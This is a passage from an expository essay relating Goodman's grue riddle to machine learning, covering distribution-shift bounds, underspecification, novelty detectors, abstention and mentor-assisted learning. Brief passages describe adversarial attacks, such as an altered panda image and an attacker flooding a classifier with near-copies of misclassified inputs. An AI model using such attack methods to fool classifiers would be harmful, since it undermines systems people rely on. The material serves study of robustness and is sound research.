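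### Is a boundary more than examples?

No list of correct sums contains the instruction "Accept only whole numbers from 0 to 56". A critic could say that a defender who adds this instruction concedes the grue objection, because the system is then no longer specified only by examples.

Strictly speaking, the critic is right that a system with an explicit boundary is not specified only by examples. But Kumar and Garrabrant avoided verbal instructions because a system that understands them probably has a model of people, and a range check needs only two numbers and a comparison. The program carries out the check as written instead of inferring it, so it can't learn a grue-like version by mistake. The check also contains no information about which output is right. A boundary of this kind therefore seems harmless for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose.

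If the designer instead taught the boundary by showing the system acceptable and unacceptable inputs, many boundaries would fit those examples too, and Goodman's problem would arise again. Detectors that learn to recognise novel inputs have this problem.

A lot depends on whether instruments can check the boundary. With a clock, a satellite receiver and a speedometer, a car can check whether it is in its set area, in daylight and below 25 mph. Standardland's other example is a system for slow traffic on freeways "under fair weather conditions" with good lane markings. ISO 34503, described in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a taxonomy and a format for writing such conditions formally instead of in natural language. But the car still has to determine from its sensors whether the lane markings are good. It would probably rely on a component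 trained on examples to do so, and that component would also need to generalise.

Intended-purpose rules are written in natural language, but only people need to read them, so they give the designer no reason to build a model of humans into the machine. However, the rules limit the system's inputs only as long as people follow them, and the AI Act's provision for foreseeable misuse is based on the assumption that some won't.

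ACAS Xu has the clearest boundary of these cases, but its task was also the most fully specified before anyone trained a neural network. Engineers had already formalised it in a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, which produced a table that scores each possible advisory. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planners have no such table. They could easily limit the system to cities of a certain size and number of stations, but they would still have to find examples that show what a good transit network is.

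## Does the agreement survive a shift in the inputs?

Even when a system receives only permitted inputs, the mix can differ from the one its examples came from. Suppose the fracture software learned mainly from X-rays of young athletes, and a hospital then uses it mainly on people over 80. A check that patients are adults would let every X-ray through. The software's accuracy would depend on how often its rule goes wrong on older bones, and the examples may contain very little evidence about that.

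### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Scott Aaronson, Lin Lin Lee and Jiawei Li, treats grue as a case of distribution shift. In their example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. The rule "name the animal" fits all the examples, but so does "name the animal if the top-left pixel is red, and otherwise name the other animal".

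In symbols, let x₁ be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it isn't. The intended rule is f(x) = x₁. The other rule is h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The two rules agree as long as x₂ is 0. If x₂ is always 1 in use, h calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Goodman's riddle has the same form, with x₂ indicating whether the date is before or after t.

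A million more images with a red top-left pixel wouldn't eliminate h, because h gets them all right. The earlier bounds don't help either, since they only cover inputs from the same distribution as the examples. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says he would like theorems that help explain success on shifted inputs. He sees much of AI alignment as a problem of this kind. Any model a reputable company releases will have behaved well in tests, and the question is what it will do with prompts unlike those it was trained on.

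### How much can the mix change?

Keep D for the deployment distribution, and write E for the distribution of the examples. Aaronson, Lee and Li measure the overlap between them with the "weight ratio":

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of Pr_E[S] / Pr_D[S], over all sets of inputs S with Pr_D[S] ≥ ε

We consider every set of inputs that makes up at least a fraction ε of use, and find the one that the examples under-represent most.

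Suppose ρ(ε) is at least r. Then any rule that errs on less than rε of the example distribution errs on less than ε of the deployment inputs. Otherwise, its mistakes would form a set that makes up at least ε of the deployment inputs but less than rε of the example distribution, and the ratio for that set would be below r, contradicting the assumption. So the designer can use the ordinary bound with rε in place of ε.

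Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the examples but 10% of use, and nothing else changes. A rule that is wrong on exactly these inputs has an error rate of 0.1% on the example distribution and 10% in use, so r is 0.1/10, or 0.01. To keep the error rate in use below 1%, the designer has to get the error rate on the example distribution below 0.01%. With the 40-bit rule language from earlier, that takes about 323,000 examples instead of 3,230.

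If this kind of input never occurs in the example distribution, the ratio is 0, and no number of examples gives a guarantee. This is the case for emeralds from after t when all the examples come from before t.

The definition leaves some room for rare new inputs, because it excludes sets that make up less than ε of use. Suppose new inputs make up only 0.5% of use, and the designer can accept a 1% error rate. In the worst case the rule gets all the new inputs wrong, which uses up half the allowance, so its error rate on the rest can be only about 0.5%. The ratio is then about 0.5, and roughly 6,400 examples are enough. This supports the statistical version of the bounded-deployment reply, but only if someone can put a limit on how common the new inputs will be.

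### Rules that use few features

The weight ratio reflects every change in the inputs, even one that makes no difference to either rule. If all the photographs the system meets in use show snow and none of the training photographs did, the ratio is 0, even though a rule based only on the animal's ears would work as well as before.

Aaronson, Lee and Li deal with this by considering which features a rule uses. Suppose n features describe each input. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them, and Feat(h) is the set of features that h depends on. Their main theorem assumes that the intended rule f is k-sparse. It says that, up to a constant factor, the designer needs

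(V + k log n) / ε × log(1/(δε))

random examples, where V is the VC dimension of the rules the language allows on k chosen features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits these examples is then right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of deployment inputs, for any deployment distribution that matches the example distribution on Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f), the features that either rule uses.

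The proof takes three steps:

1. By the ordinary same-distribution theorem, every surviving k-sparse rule disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of the example distribution. The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which k features matter.
2. Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses.
3. Those features have the same distribution in use as in the examples, so h and f disagree equally often in both.

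At most 2k features have to stay as they were, even if there are millions, and all the others can change in any way.

Step 1 requires relatively few examples. Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images with a million pixels, and the language contains every rule that depends on at most five pixels. By the finite bound from earlier, about 9,100 examples are enough for a 1% error rate at 99% confidence, and most of them are needed to find the five pixels.

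The condition has to cover the features of the learned rule as well as those of the intended rule. In the red pixel case, cats and dogs could be exactly as common in use as in the examples, so that the distribution of x₁ is unchanged, and h would still be wrong about every image once x₂ became 1. The condition also has to cover the joint distribution of the features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the examples and always opposite in use, but each is 1 half the time in both settings. A system that learned to answer x₂ instead of x₁ would always be wrong in use, even though each feature taken alone has the same distribution as before.

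The designer may be able to check half of this condition. If the learned rule is short enough to read, the designer can see that it uses the top-left pixel and ask whether that pixel will stay red. Examples alone don't show which features the intended rule uses, but the designer may well know that the corner of the picture has nothing to do with cats. That knowledge goes beyond the examples, but like a range check, it doesn't require the machine to model anyone.

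The last version of the theorem combines the two ideas. The features that either rule uses can change in distribution, as long as their weight ratio is at least r. The designer again replaces ε with rε.

### Who decides what counts as a feature?

A preference for rules with few features favours f over h, because f uses only x₁ and h uses both. But suppose the machine receives y = x₁ XOR x₂ in place of x₁, along with x₂. It can still recover x₁ as y XOR x₂. But h now equals y, while f depends on both y and x₂, so a machine that prefers rules with few features will learn h, the grue-like rule.

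This is Goodman's symmetry again, and Aaronson, Lee and Li admit that a different encoding would favour the XOR rule. They assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. This assumption plays the role that entrenchment played for Goodman, but it suits engineers better because a designer chooses a machine's sensors and can often find out what they measure. The designer can still get this wrong, as with Thorn and Schurz's agent Tamara, whose sensor detected grue.

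Choosing a good sensor solves only part of the problem in the cat example. A camera reports pixels, not "cat" or "cat XOR pixel colour", and whether the pixels show a cat probably depends on thousands of them. In that encoding f uses thousands of features and h uses at most one more, so the preference for f is very slight, or absent if f already uses the top-left pixel. The theorem's condition would also cover most of the image. For the theorem to be of much use, the designer needs an encoding in which "cat" is a single feature or a handful of them. If the machine learns that encoding from examples, the theorem doesn't rule out that it will learn y instead of x₁.

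Aaronson, Lee and Li partly reduce the dependence on encoding by using subspace juntas, which are rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features rather than on a few features. Any reversible linear transformation of the features leaves the number of sums a rule needs unchanged. But XOR is not linear in the features, so this doesn't answer Goodman. With yes-or-no features, it even removes the original difference between the two rules, because x₁ XOR x₂ is 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ equals 1, so h needs only one sum, just like f. The reason to prefer f would then have to be that it applies a simpler test to its sum, but simplicity depends on the encoding too.

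### From California to Texas

Aaronson, Lee and Li also tried the idea on 2024 US census survey data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which 287 belonged to the features that a standard benchmark uses to predict income. The model added up the columns, each multiplied by a weight, and a penalty pushed many weights to exactly zero. The researchers relaxed the penalty in 17 steps, which let the model use more and more columns.

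The accuracies below are averages over five random splits of the Californian data, and give equal importance to people above and below $50,000.

| Columns in use | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Someone with only the Californian data would have no reason to prefer 102 columns to 702. In Texas, the model with 702 columns was 9.5 percentage points worse. Some of its columns stood for categories that occurred only in California, so they were zero for every Texan.

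The researchers caution that this shows an association between sparsity and accuracy after a shift, but doesn't test the theorem's condition. They measured how much each column's distribution changed between the states, but not how much the joint distribution changed, and nobody knows which features the true rule for incomes would use. The number of columns also can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The final relaxation of the penalty added only about one column on average, yet accuracy in Texas fell by another 1.7 points. The sizes of the weights probably matter too.

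No rule predicts everyone's income perfectly, so the theorem for error-free rules doesn't apply here. The paper has another version for such cases, but its guarantee is loose. The experiment achieved error rates of roughly 12% in California and 13% in Texas. If those are about the best possible, the guarantee still allows an error rate of about 37% in Texas, even if the relevant features don't shift at all.

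### Comparing disagreements instead of inputs

An older approach measures a shift by its effect on disagreements between rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take any two rules in the language and compare how often they disagree in the example distribution with how often they disagree in use. Let d be the largest difference that any pair produces. (Their own measure is twice this.) Let λ be the lowest total that any single rule in the language achieves when one adds up its error rates on the two distributions. Then for every rule h in the language,

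error of h in use ≤ error of h on the example distribution + d + λ

To see why, let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong in use, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. So the error of h in use is at most its rate of disagreement with h* in use, plus the error of h* in use.
2. By the definition of d, h and h* disagree at most d more often in use than in the example distribution.
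3. In the example distribution, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates there.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two error rates of h* sum to λ.

In the earlier case, where a kind of input went from 0.1% of the examples to 10% of use, d is 9.9 percentage points if two rules in the language disagree on exactly those inputs. A rule that errs on 0.1% of the example distribution could then err on 10% of inputs in use, which matches the earlier calculation. But d is added to the error rate however many examples the designer supplies, so this bound never falls below 9.9%. The bound based on the weight ratio multiplies the error rate instead, so 323,000 examples could bring that bound down to 1%.

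The older bound has a different advantage, which is that the designer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs if the language has finite VC dimension. A program can also look for the shift by trying to tell the example inputs from the deployment inputs. The more accurately it separates them, the further apart the two sets of inputs are.

In the emerald case, the examples run up to June and use starts in September. If the inputs are dates and the language has a version of grue for every t, "always green" and "grue with a switch in July" agree on every example but disagree on every emerald in use. So d is 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing. If the designer hides the date and the language contains only "always green" and "always blue", those two rules disagree about every stone in both periods, so d is 0. The designer still needs λ to be small. It is 0 if emeralds stay green and 100% if they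 all turn blue. The designer can't tell which from unlabelled emeralds, however many there are, because λ depends on the right answers in use.

### What no learner can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no learner can avoid these terms by studying the unlabelled deployment inputs before choosing its rule.

They consider three assumptions: d is small, λ is small, and the change in inputs is a "covariate shift", which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. A small d and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, as the bound above suggests. Covariate shift with only one of those two isn't enough, whatever method the learner uses.

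One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The examples come from the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points. The language contains only rules that answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Because the two sets of points alternate along the line, no pair of these rules distinguishes them much, so d is tiny.

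Consider two possible intended rules that both give 0 at the odd points. At the even points, one always gives 1 and the other always gives 0. The learner receives the same examples and unlabelled inputs in either case, so it can't tell which rule the designer intended. Any answer it gives at an even point is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

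Covariate shift holds here because no input changes its answer. So the stable relation between inputs and answers that Shafer emphasised isn't enough, even for a learner that knows which inputs are coming. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add much stronger assumptions and find that the number of inputs a learner must see still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But most of the inputs it sees can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

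A popular remedy is to give more weight to the examples that most resemble the deployment inputs, which can help or do great harm. Suppose the examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The language again contains only cut-off rules. The best of these on the examples answers 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, which is wrong only above 0.9. If all the deployment inputs lie above 0.9, the rule gets every one wrong. Reweighting fixes this, because the few examples above 0.9 now count most and their answer is 1.

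But suppose the right answer above 0.9 was 1 in the examples and is 0 in use. Then the original rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The learner can't tell from its data which of the two cases it faces. Ben-David and colleagues show that interleaving the points, as in the previous construction, creates the same problem even when the right answer for each input stays the same.

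Some systems instead learn an encoding under which the example inputs and deployment inputs look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* proves with a counterexample that this doesn't guarantee correct answers in deployment either, even if the system makes few errors on the examples. In a made-up case, a network gives the code 1 to cats in summer photographs and dogs in winter ones, and the code 0 to the rest. The code is "cat XOR winter", which is something like grue. If cats and dogs are equally common in both seasons, each code turns up half the time in summer and in winter. But a system that learns in summer to answer "cat" for code 1 and "dog" for code 0 will get every winter photograph wrong, despite making no mistakes in summer.

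All these results concern learners that never see a labelled deployment input. In the column of names, Flash Fill could highlight a doubtful row and ask the user about it. In the line example, the answer at one even point would show which of the two rules the designer meant.

### Equally good rules that come apart

The rules in these proofs are artificial, but ordinary training can also produce rules that agree on the examples and differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

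Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and L is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/L. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/L but not β or L separately. For example, β = 0.2 with L = 10 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does β = 1.1 with L = 1. By the model's equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 0.4% with the second.

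The switching condition is that the disease has spread far enough for susceptible people to become scarcer, so neither of these epidemics is contrived in the way that grue is. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of L at which the fitting procedure started. They note that epidemiologists deal with this by using other information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

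Another case uses real genetic data from the UK Biobank. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of one variant from every correlated group. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied much more on people the researchers classed as non-British. A model's accuracy on British people was a poor predictor of its accuracy on non-British people (the rank correlation was 0.135). The number of variants couldn't have predicted which models would do better on non-British people, since all the models used the same number.

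The researchers distinguish such failures from cases where the examples favour the wrong rule. They cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks helped predict cancer in the examples, but they would be missing if the system saw the skin before a doctor had marked it.

Aaronson, Lee and Li's 2026 theorem is a more recent attempt to say when surviving rules will carry over to new inputs, but it doesn't rule out a rule that relies on the ink. "Is there ink?" depends on one feature, while a rule based on the spot itself needs many, so a preference for sparse rules could favour the ink rule. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learned rule uses ink as a feature and the distribution of ink changes.

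*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, discusses rules that depend on features people can't see. In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people noticed no difference, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner reports that a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues undermined many researchers' assumption that the network had picked up meaningless noise from its training data. Networks trained only on manipulated images classified ordinary photographs well. When the team removed the invisible features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

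So the features seem to carry real information about what a photograph shows. Buckner connects this with Willard Van Orman Quine's reply to Goodman. Quine argued that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that tracks useful properties, so we have some reason to trust predicates that seem natural to us. Even if Quine is right, other predicates might work just as well for prediction, and neural networks may have found some.

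Because the bounded-deployment reply concerns only outputs, it allows a network that relies on invisible features and works well for its users on ordinary photographs. The network's switching condition is that someone alters the image on purpose. Altered images are almost absent from the examples, so if they make up more than ε of use, the weight ratio is close to 0. An attacker can also choose how common they are.

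### When the tasks change

All the shifts so far affect the inputs to a single task. In programming by example, the tasks themselves can also change. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, trained language models to do programming by example. The model proposes tens or hundreds of programs, and the system discards those that don't reproduce the examples and picks one of the rest.

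A model with 7 billion parameters solved 76% of a set of hard text-editing tasks when its training tasks were based on other tasks from the same collection. It solved 59% when they came from a different, generally easier collection. The choice of training tasks made a difference of 17 percentage points for this model, though newer models would probably do better in both conditions.

This result is only indirect evidence about grue-like rules, because each task has its own intended rule and the model learned how to guess rules from examples. When the tasks are unfamiliar, the model may propose no program that fits the examples, so the user can see that it has failed. When Li and Ellis trained a model on clean computer graphics and gave it a hand drawing, most of the programs it proposed didn't fit the drawing, but with enough attempts it still produced reasonable ones. A wrong program that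 does fit the examples is more of a problem. On the text-editing tasks, a larger model proposed at least one correct program 88% of the time but returned a correct one only 82% of the time. In the other 6% of cases, it had a correct program available but returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples.

Older systems such as Flash Fill make no statistical assumption about which tasks they will be given. Some always find a program that fits the examples if their small language contains one, but that language may contain no correct program for an unusual task. In Li and Ellis's tests, Flash Fill solved 33% of the same hard tasks.

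Li and Ellis also reduced the loss by letting the model attempt tasks of the new kind, keeping the programs that fitted the examples, and using them to generate more training tasks. This raised the share of new tasks it solved by about 10 percentage points or more in each of three areas, and roughly tripled it for programs that draw pictures. The gains came on tasks similar to ones the model could already solve occasionally. It never solved the very different ones, although a model trained on that kind of task could solve them. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), which uses language models to infer laws of sound change, concludes from their work that such training helps as long as the training and test distributions overlap.

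## Can a system recognise a novel input and decline it?

A range check can reject an input because somebody has written down the limit. If nobody can write one down, a designer can train a detector to compare each new input with the examples and reject any that look unfamiliar. With a perfect detector, novel inputs would never reach the learned rule, and the bounded-deployment reply would depend much less on what users submit. But the detector also learns from examples, and it has to classify kinds of input that those examples leave out.

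### How do detectors score an input?

Most detectors give each input a score and abstain if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Some estimate density, which is how tightly the examples cluster around the new input. Others use the distance to the nearest example, or the classifier's confidence, which is the score it gives its top answer. Confidence requires no extra computation, but a classifier can give a wrong answer a high score, as the network did when it labelled the altered panda a gibbon.

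Designers often have no novel inputs to test the threshold on, so they set it using familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common choice of letting 95% of familiar inputs pass. The system then declines about one familiar input in twenty, and the designer still doesn't know how many novel inputs will get through.

The 95% figure doesn't determine which inputs pass, either. A detector for adults' heights could exclude the tallest 5%, the shortest 5% or a narrow band in the middle. Density-based detectors exclude the inputs with the lowest density, which seems natural but has worked badly in some tests. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to flag photographs of house numbers as outliers.

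One explanation is that inputs with many features rarely lie where the density is highest. If 10,000 independent measurements each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all are exactly average, but nearly every input lies about 100 standard deviations from that point. Some detectors therefore accept inputs whose density is close to the typical value. Other researchers blame inaccurate density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even with perfect estimates.

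### Novelty depends on the encoding

Suppose a mine's emeralds all have the same shape and are up to 10 mm wide, and the proportion narrower than x mm is (x/10)². A detector declines the 5% of stones whose measurements fall where the density is lowest. If it measures width, the density is lowest at the narrow end, so it declines stones narrower than 2.24 mm. If it measures volume, the small stones bunch together and the large ones spread out, so the density is lowest among the largest stones and it declines those wider than 9.75 mm. If it measures surface area, the density is the same everywhere, so it has no basis for declining one stone rather than another.

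All three detectors have the exact distribution, and anyone can calculate each measurement from the others. The general rule for a reversible re-encoding g of a single number is

density of g(x) = density of x / |g′(x)|

so the density falls wherever the new encoding spreads inputs apart. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some re-encoding makes the density uniform, and others can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

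Distance has the same problem, and here the parallel with Goodman is exact. Suppose the examples are green stones from before t, and a detector counts how many recorded features of a new stone differ from theirs. If the features are colour and period, a green stone from after t differs in one feature and a blue stone from the same period differs in two. If colour is recorded as grue or bleen instead of green or blue, the green stone is bleen and differs in two features, while the blue stone is grue and differs only in its period. A detector that allows one difference therefore accepts only the green stone under the first encoding and only the blue stone under the second.

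Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a good classifier should reach the same answers under any reversible encoding. For instance, enough labelled stones from after t would eliminate grue. But no amount of data would let a density-based detector determine whether a 2 mm stone or a 10 mm stone is the outlier. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers need to state their assumptions about what counts as an outlier, which means specifying something beyond the examples.

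### When can a detector learn what is novel?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which follows a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, gives conditions under which a detector can learn from familiar inputs alone. One necessary condition is that a single rule in the language can do as well as possible on both familiar and novel inputs.

This condition fails if the two kinds of input overlap. An X-ray of an 80-year-old may look just like one of a young athlete. A detector can avoid mistakes on the athletes by accepting everything, or on the older patients by declining everything, but if it sees only the image, it cannot accept the athlete's X-ray and decline an identical one from an older patient.

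Detection can be hard to learn even without overlap. The paper proves that, in one setting without overlap, a detector can learn only if the rule language contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that calls everything novel. If there are finitely many possible inputs, a detector with such a language can memorise the ones it has seen and call the rest novel. This works once the detector has seen every familiar input, but it will never see every familiar photograph, so it would decline almost everything.

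Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. They explain part of the gap by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Many of the negative results require one number to be enough for every distribution, and several become positive without that condition. Under this weaker requirement, however, a designer who doesn't know the distribution may be unable to tell when there are enough examples.

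How well detection works in practice also depends on the kind of novelty. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand wall during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" both fit everything the agent has seen. Moving the coin hardly changes the picture, but then only "get the coin" still works. When Tu Trinh and three collaborators tested ways of detecting this kind of change in 2024, sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without finishing it.

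### Declining when the surviving rules disagree

Some methods need no measure of similarity. Unanimous prediction, for example, declines an input if the rules that fit the examples disagree about it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies how often a system has to decline if it receives the right answer each time it declines. An opponent may choose the inputs, and every answer the system gives must be accurate, apart from a small permitted chance of failure.

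If the language is finite, contains the intended rule and all the answers are correct, the system declines at most |H| − 1 times, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. In one of their examples, a troublemaker starts a fight whenever he is at a bar, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The system can therefore predict fights without error after declining at most 379 times.

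The same method can handle some versions of grue. Suppose the language contains "always green" and one version of grue for each day of the coming year, which switches from green to blue at the start of that day. Each morning, one remaining rule predicts that the first stone will be blue and the others predict green, so the system declines it. Once a person answers "green", the remaining rules all predict green for the rest of that day's stones. The system declines 365 times in the year, the most that a language of 366 rules allows. If a mine finds 1,000 stones a day, that is only one stone in 1,000.

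But if grue can switch at any instant, the system has to decline every new stone, because some rule that fits the stones seen so far always switches between the last stone and the next. A learner allowed to guess would make at most one mistake here, but Li and colleagues don't allow any.

Avoiding mistakes can also require many refusals in finite languages. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must not guess may have to decline on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, the first makes at most 41 mistakes, and the second may have to decline roughly a million times. Some infinite languages require few refusals, though. If each input is a point on a map and the answer is its distance from an unknown place, three refusals are always enough.

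### Using the deployment inputs to decide what to decline

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, don't require a person to answer the declined inputs. Their learner receives labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs, which an attacker may have chosen. It then works as follows:

1. Train a rule h that fits all the examples.
2. Look for another rule in the language that agrees with h on every example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs.
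3. If there is one, decline every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
4. If there isn't, use h on whatever remains.

Each round removes more than ε of the batch, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds. When it ends, h is wrong on at most ε of the batch, because otherwise the intended rule would be a rival that fits all the examples, and the search would have continued. The learner never declines an example, so it rarely declines new inputs from the same distribution.

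For a language with VC dimension 1, their bound requires about 393,000 labelled examples and as many deployment inputs to keep both rates below 1% with 99% confidence. To keep both rates below ε, the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for ordinary learning without a shift, and they prove that no method can do much better in general. The guarantee also weakens if no rule is perfect. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs in both settings, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

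The learner may decline any number of deployment inputs. If the examples are emeralds from before June and the language includes a version of grue that switches in July, the learner declines every stone in a September batch. It also declines all the cat and dog photographs if the top-left pixel is no longer red and the language contains the XOR rule. Declining avoids the harm a grue-like rule could do, but leaves the user with no answers.

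Examining the whole batch of inputs helps against attackers who exploit the same mistake repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten samples of eight lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the examples alone when to abstain, coped well when half the inputs were capitals. It declined 46% of the inputs and had an error rate of 0.8%, though it also declined 21% in a test with only ordinary lower-case letters. It failed when an attacker found misclassified letters and submitted thousands of almost identical copies, each of which looked ordinary by itself. A simple version of the batch method, which declines inputs that another classifier can easily distinguish from the examples, did well against both the capitals and the copies with a suitable threshold.

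### Testing the whole batch

The search for a rival rule can take impractically long in many rule languages. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead let the learner accept or reject the batch as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the deployment distribution. The learner must also accept if that distribution is the same as the examples', which stops it from rejecting everything.

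According to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), this produced the first efficient algorithms for languages such as halfspaces, in which a flat boundary separates the two answers. These algorithms make no assumptions about the deployment distribution, but the examples must come from a convenient one, such as a bell curve. After those first algorithms, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave efficient methods for declining individual inputs in some of these languages.

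*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a condition that allows efficient testing even if no rule is perfect. Each rule must lie between two simple polynomials that are close on average over the example distribution. If simple averages of the features are nearly the same in the deployment batch, the polynomials are close there too, which limits how differently the rule can behave. The paper also proposes a stricter standard for accepted batches, because known limits on ordinary learning don't carry over directly to the existing definition.

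Rejecting a whole batch because of a slight shift would be wasteful, so some versions must accept small shifts. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives one bound in which having to accept shifts of up to 10% multiplies the unavoidable errors on the examples by about ten and adds 20 percentage points to the permitted error rate. The paper also describes another method with a smaller multiplier.

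All these tests use unlabelled deployment inputs, so they can't detect a change in the right answers, such as emeralds turning blue after the last example.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, but some can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a system that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They compare the system's and the mentor's chances of getting through T inputs without a catastrophe.

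They first prove that, in general, a system that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and the system asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess has, on average, only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the system makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

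To do better, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known language that is learnable in the ordinary sense. They also assume "local generalisation", meaning that an action the mentor recommends for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Their system follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm proposes. As T grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of inputs that need help approach zero.

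They approach zero slowly if each input has many features. With n features, the 2024 bound on the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and extends the guarantee to settings where actions have lasting effects on later inputs. The table shows the values of these formulas for a million inputs, ignoring the other factors in the bounds.

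| Features | Requests, 2024 bound | Requests, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

These are worst-case limits, so a real system might ask much less often. The 2025 paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. Its system starts with no examples and has to cover the whole space by asking, and the paper suggests that starting with a set of examples could improve the bounds considerably.

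Local generalisation also brings back the problem of similarity. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot, which normally carries a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that treats size as a single number. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. But choosing that encoding requires knowing about the jump, which works just like a switching condition. Their system doesn't need the encoding, only accurate distances to earlier inputs. They compare having those distances to having a perfect novelty detector, which they call a major open problem.

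*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses uncertainty instead of distance. Its agent starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent performs nearly as well as the best mentor in the long run, and that its own policy won't cause any given simply describable event before a mentor does. Nobody can run the agent as defined, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. Which events are simply describable depends on the programming language, so they would be different for an agent whose basic terms resembled grue and bleen.

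### What if nobody can answer?

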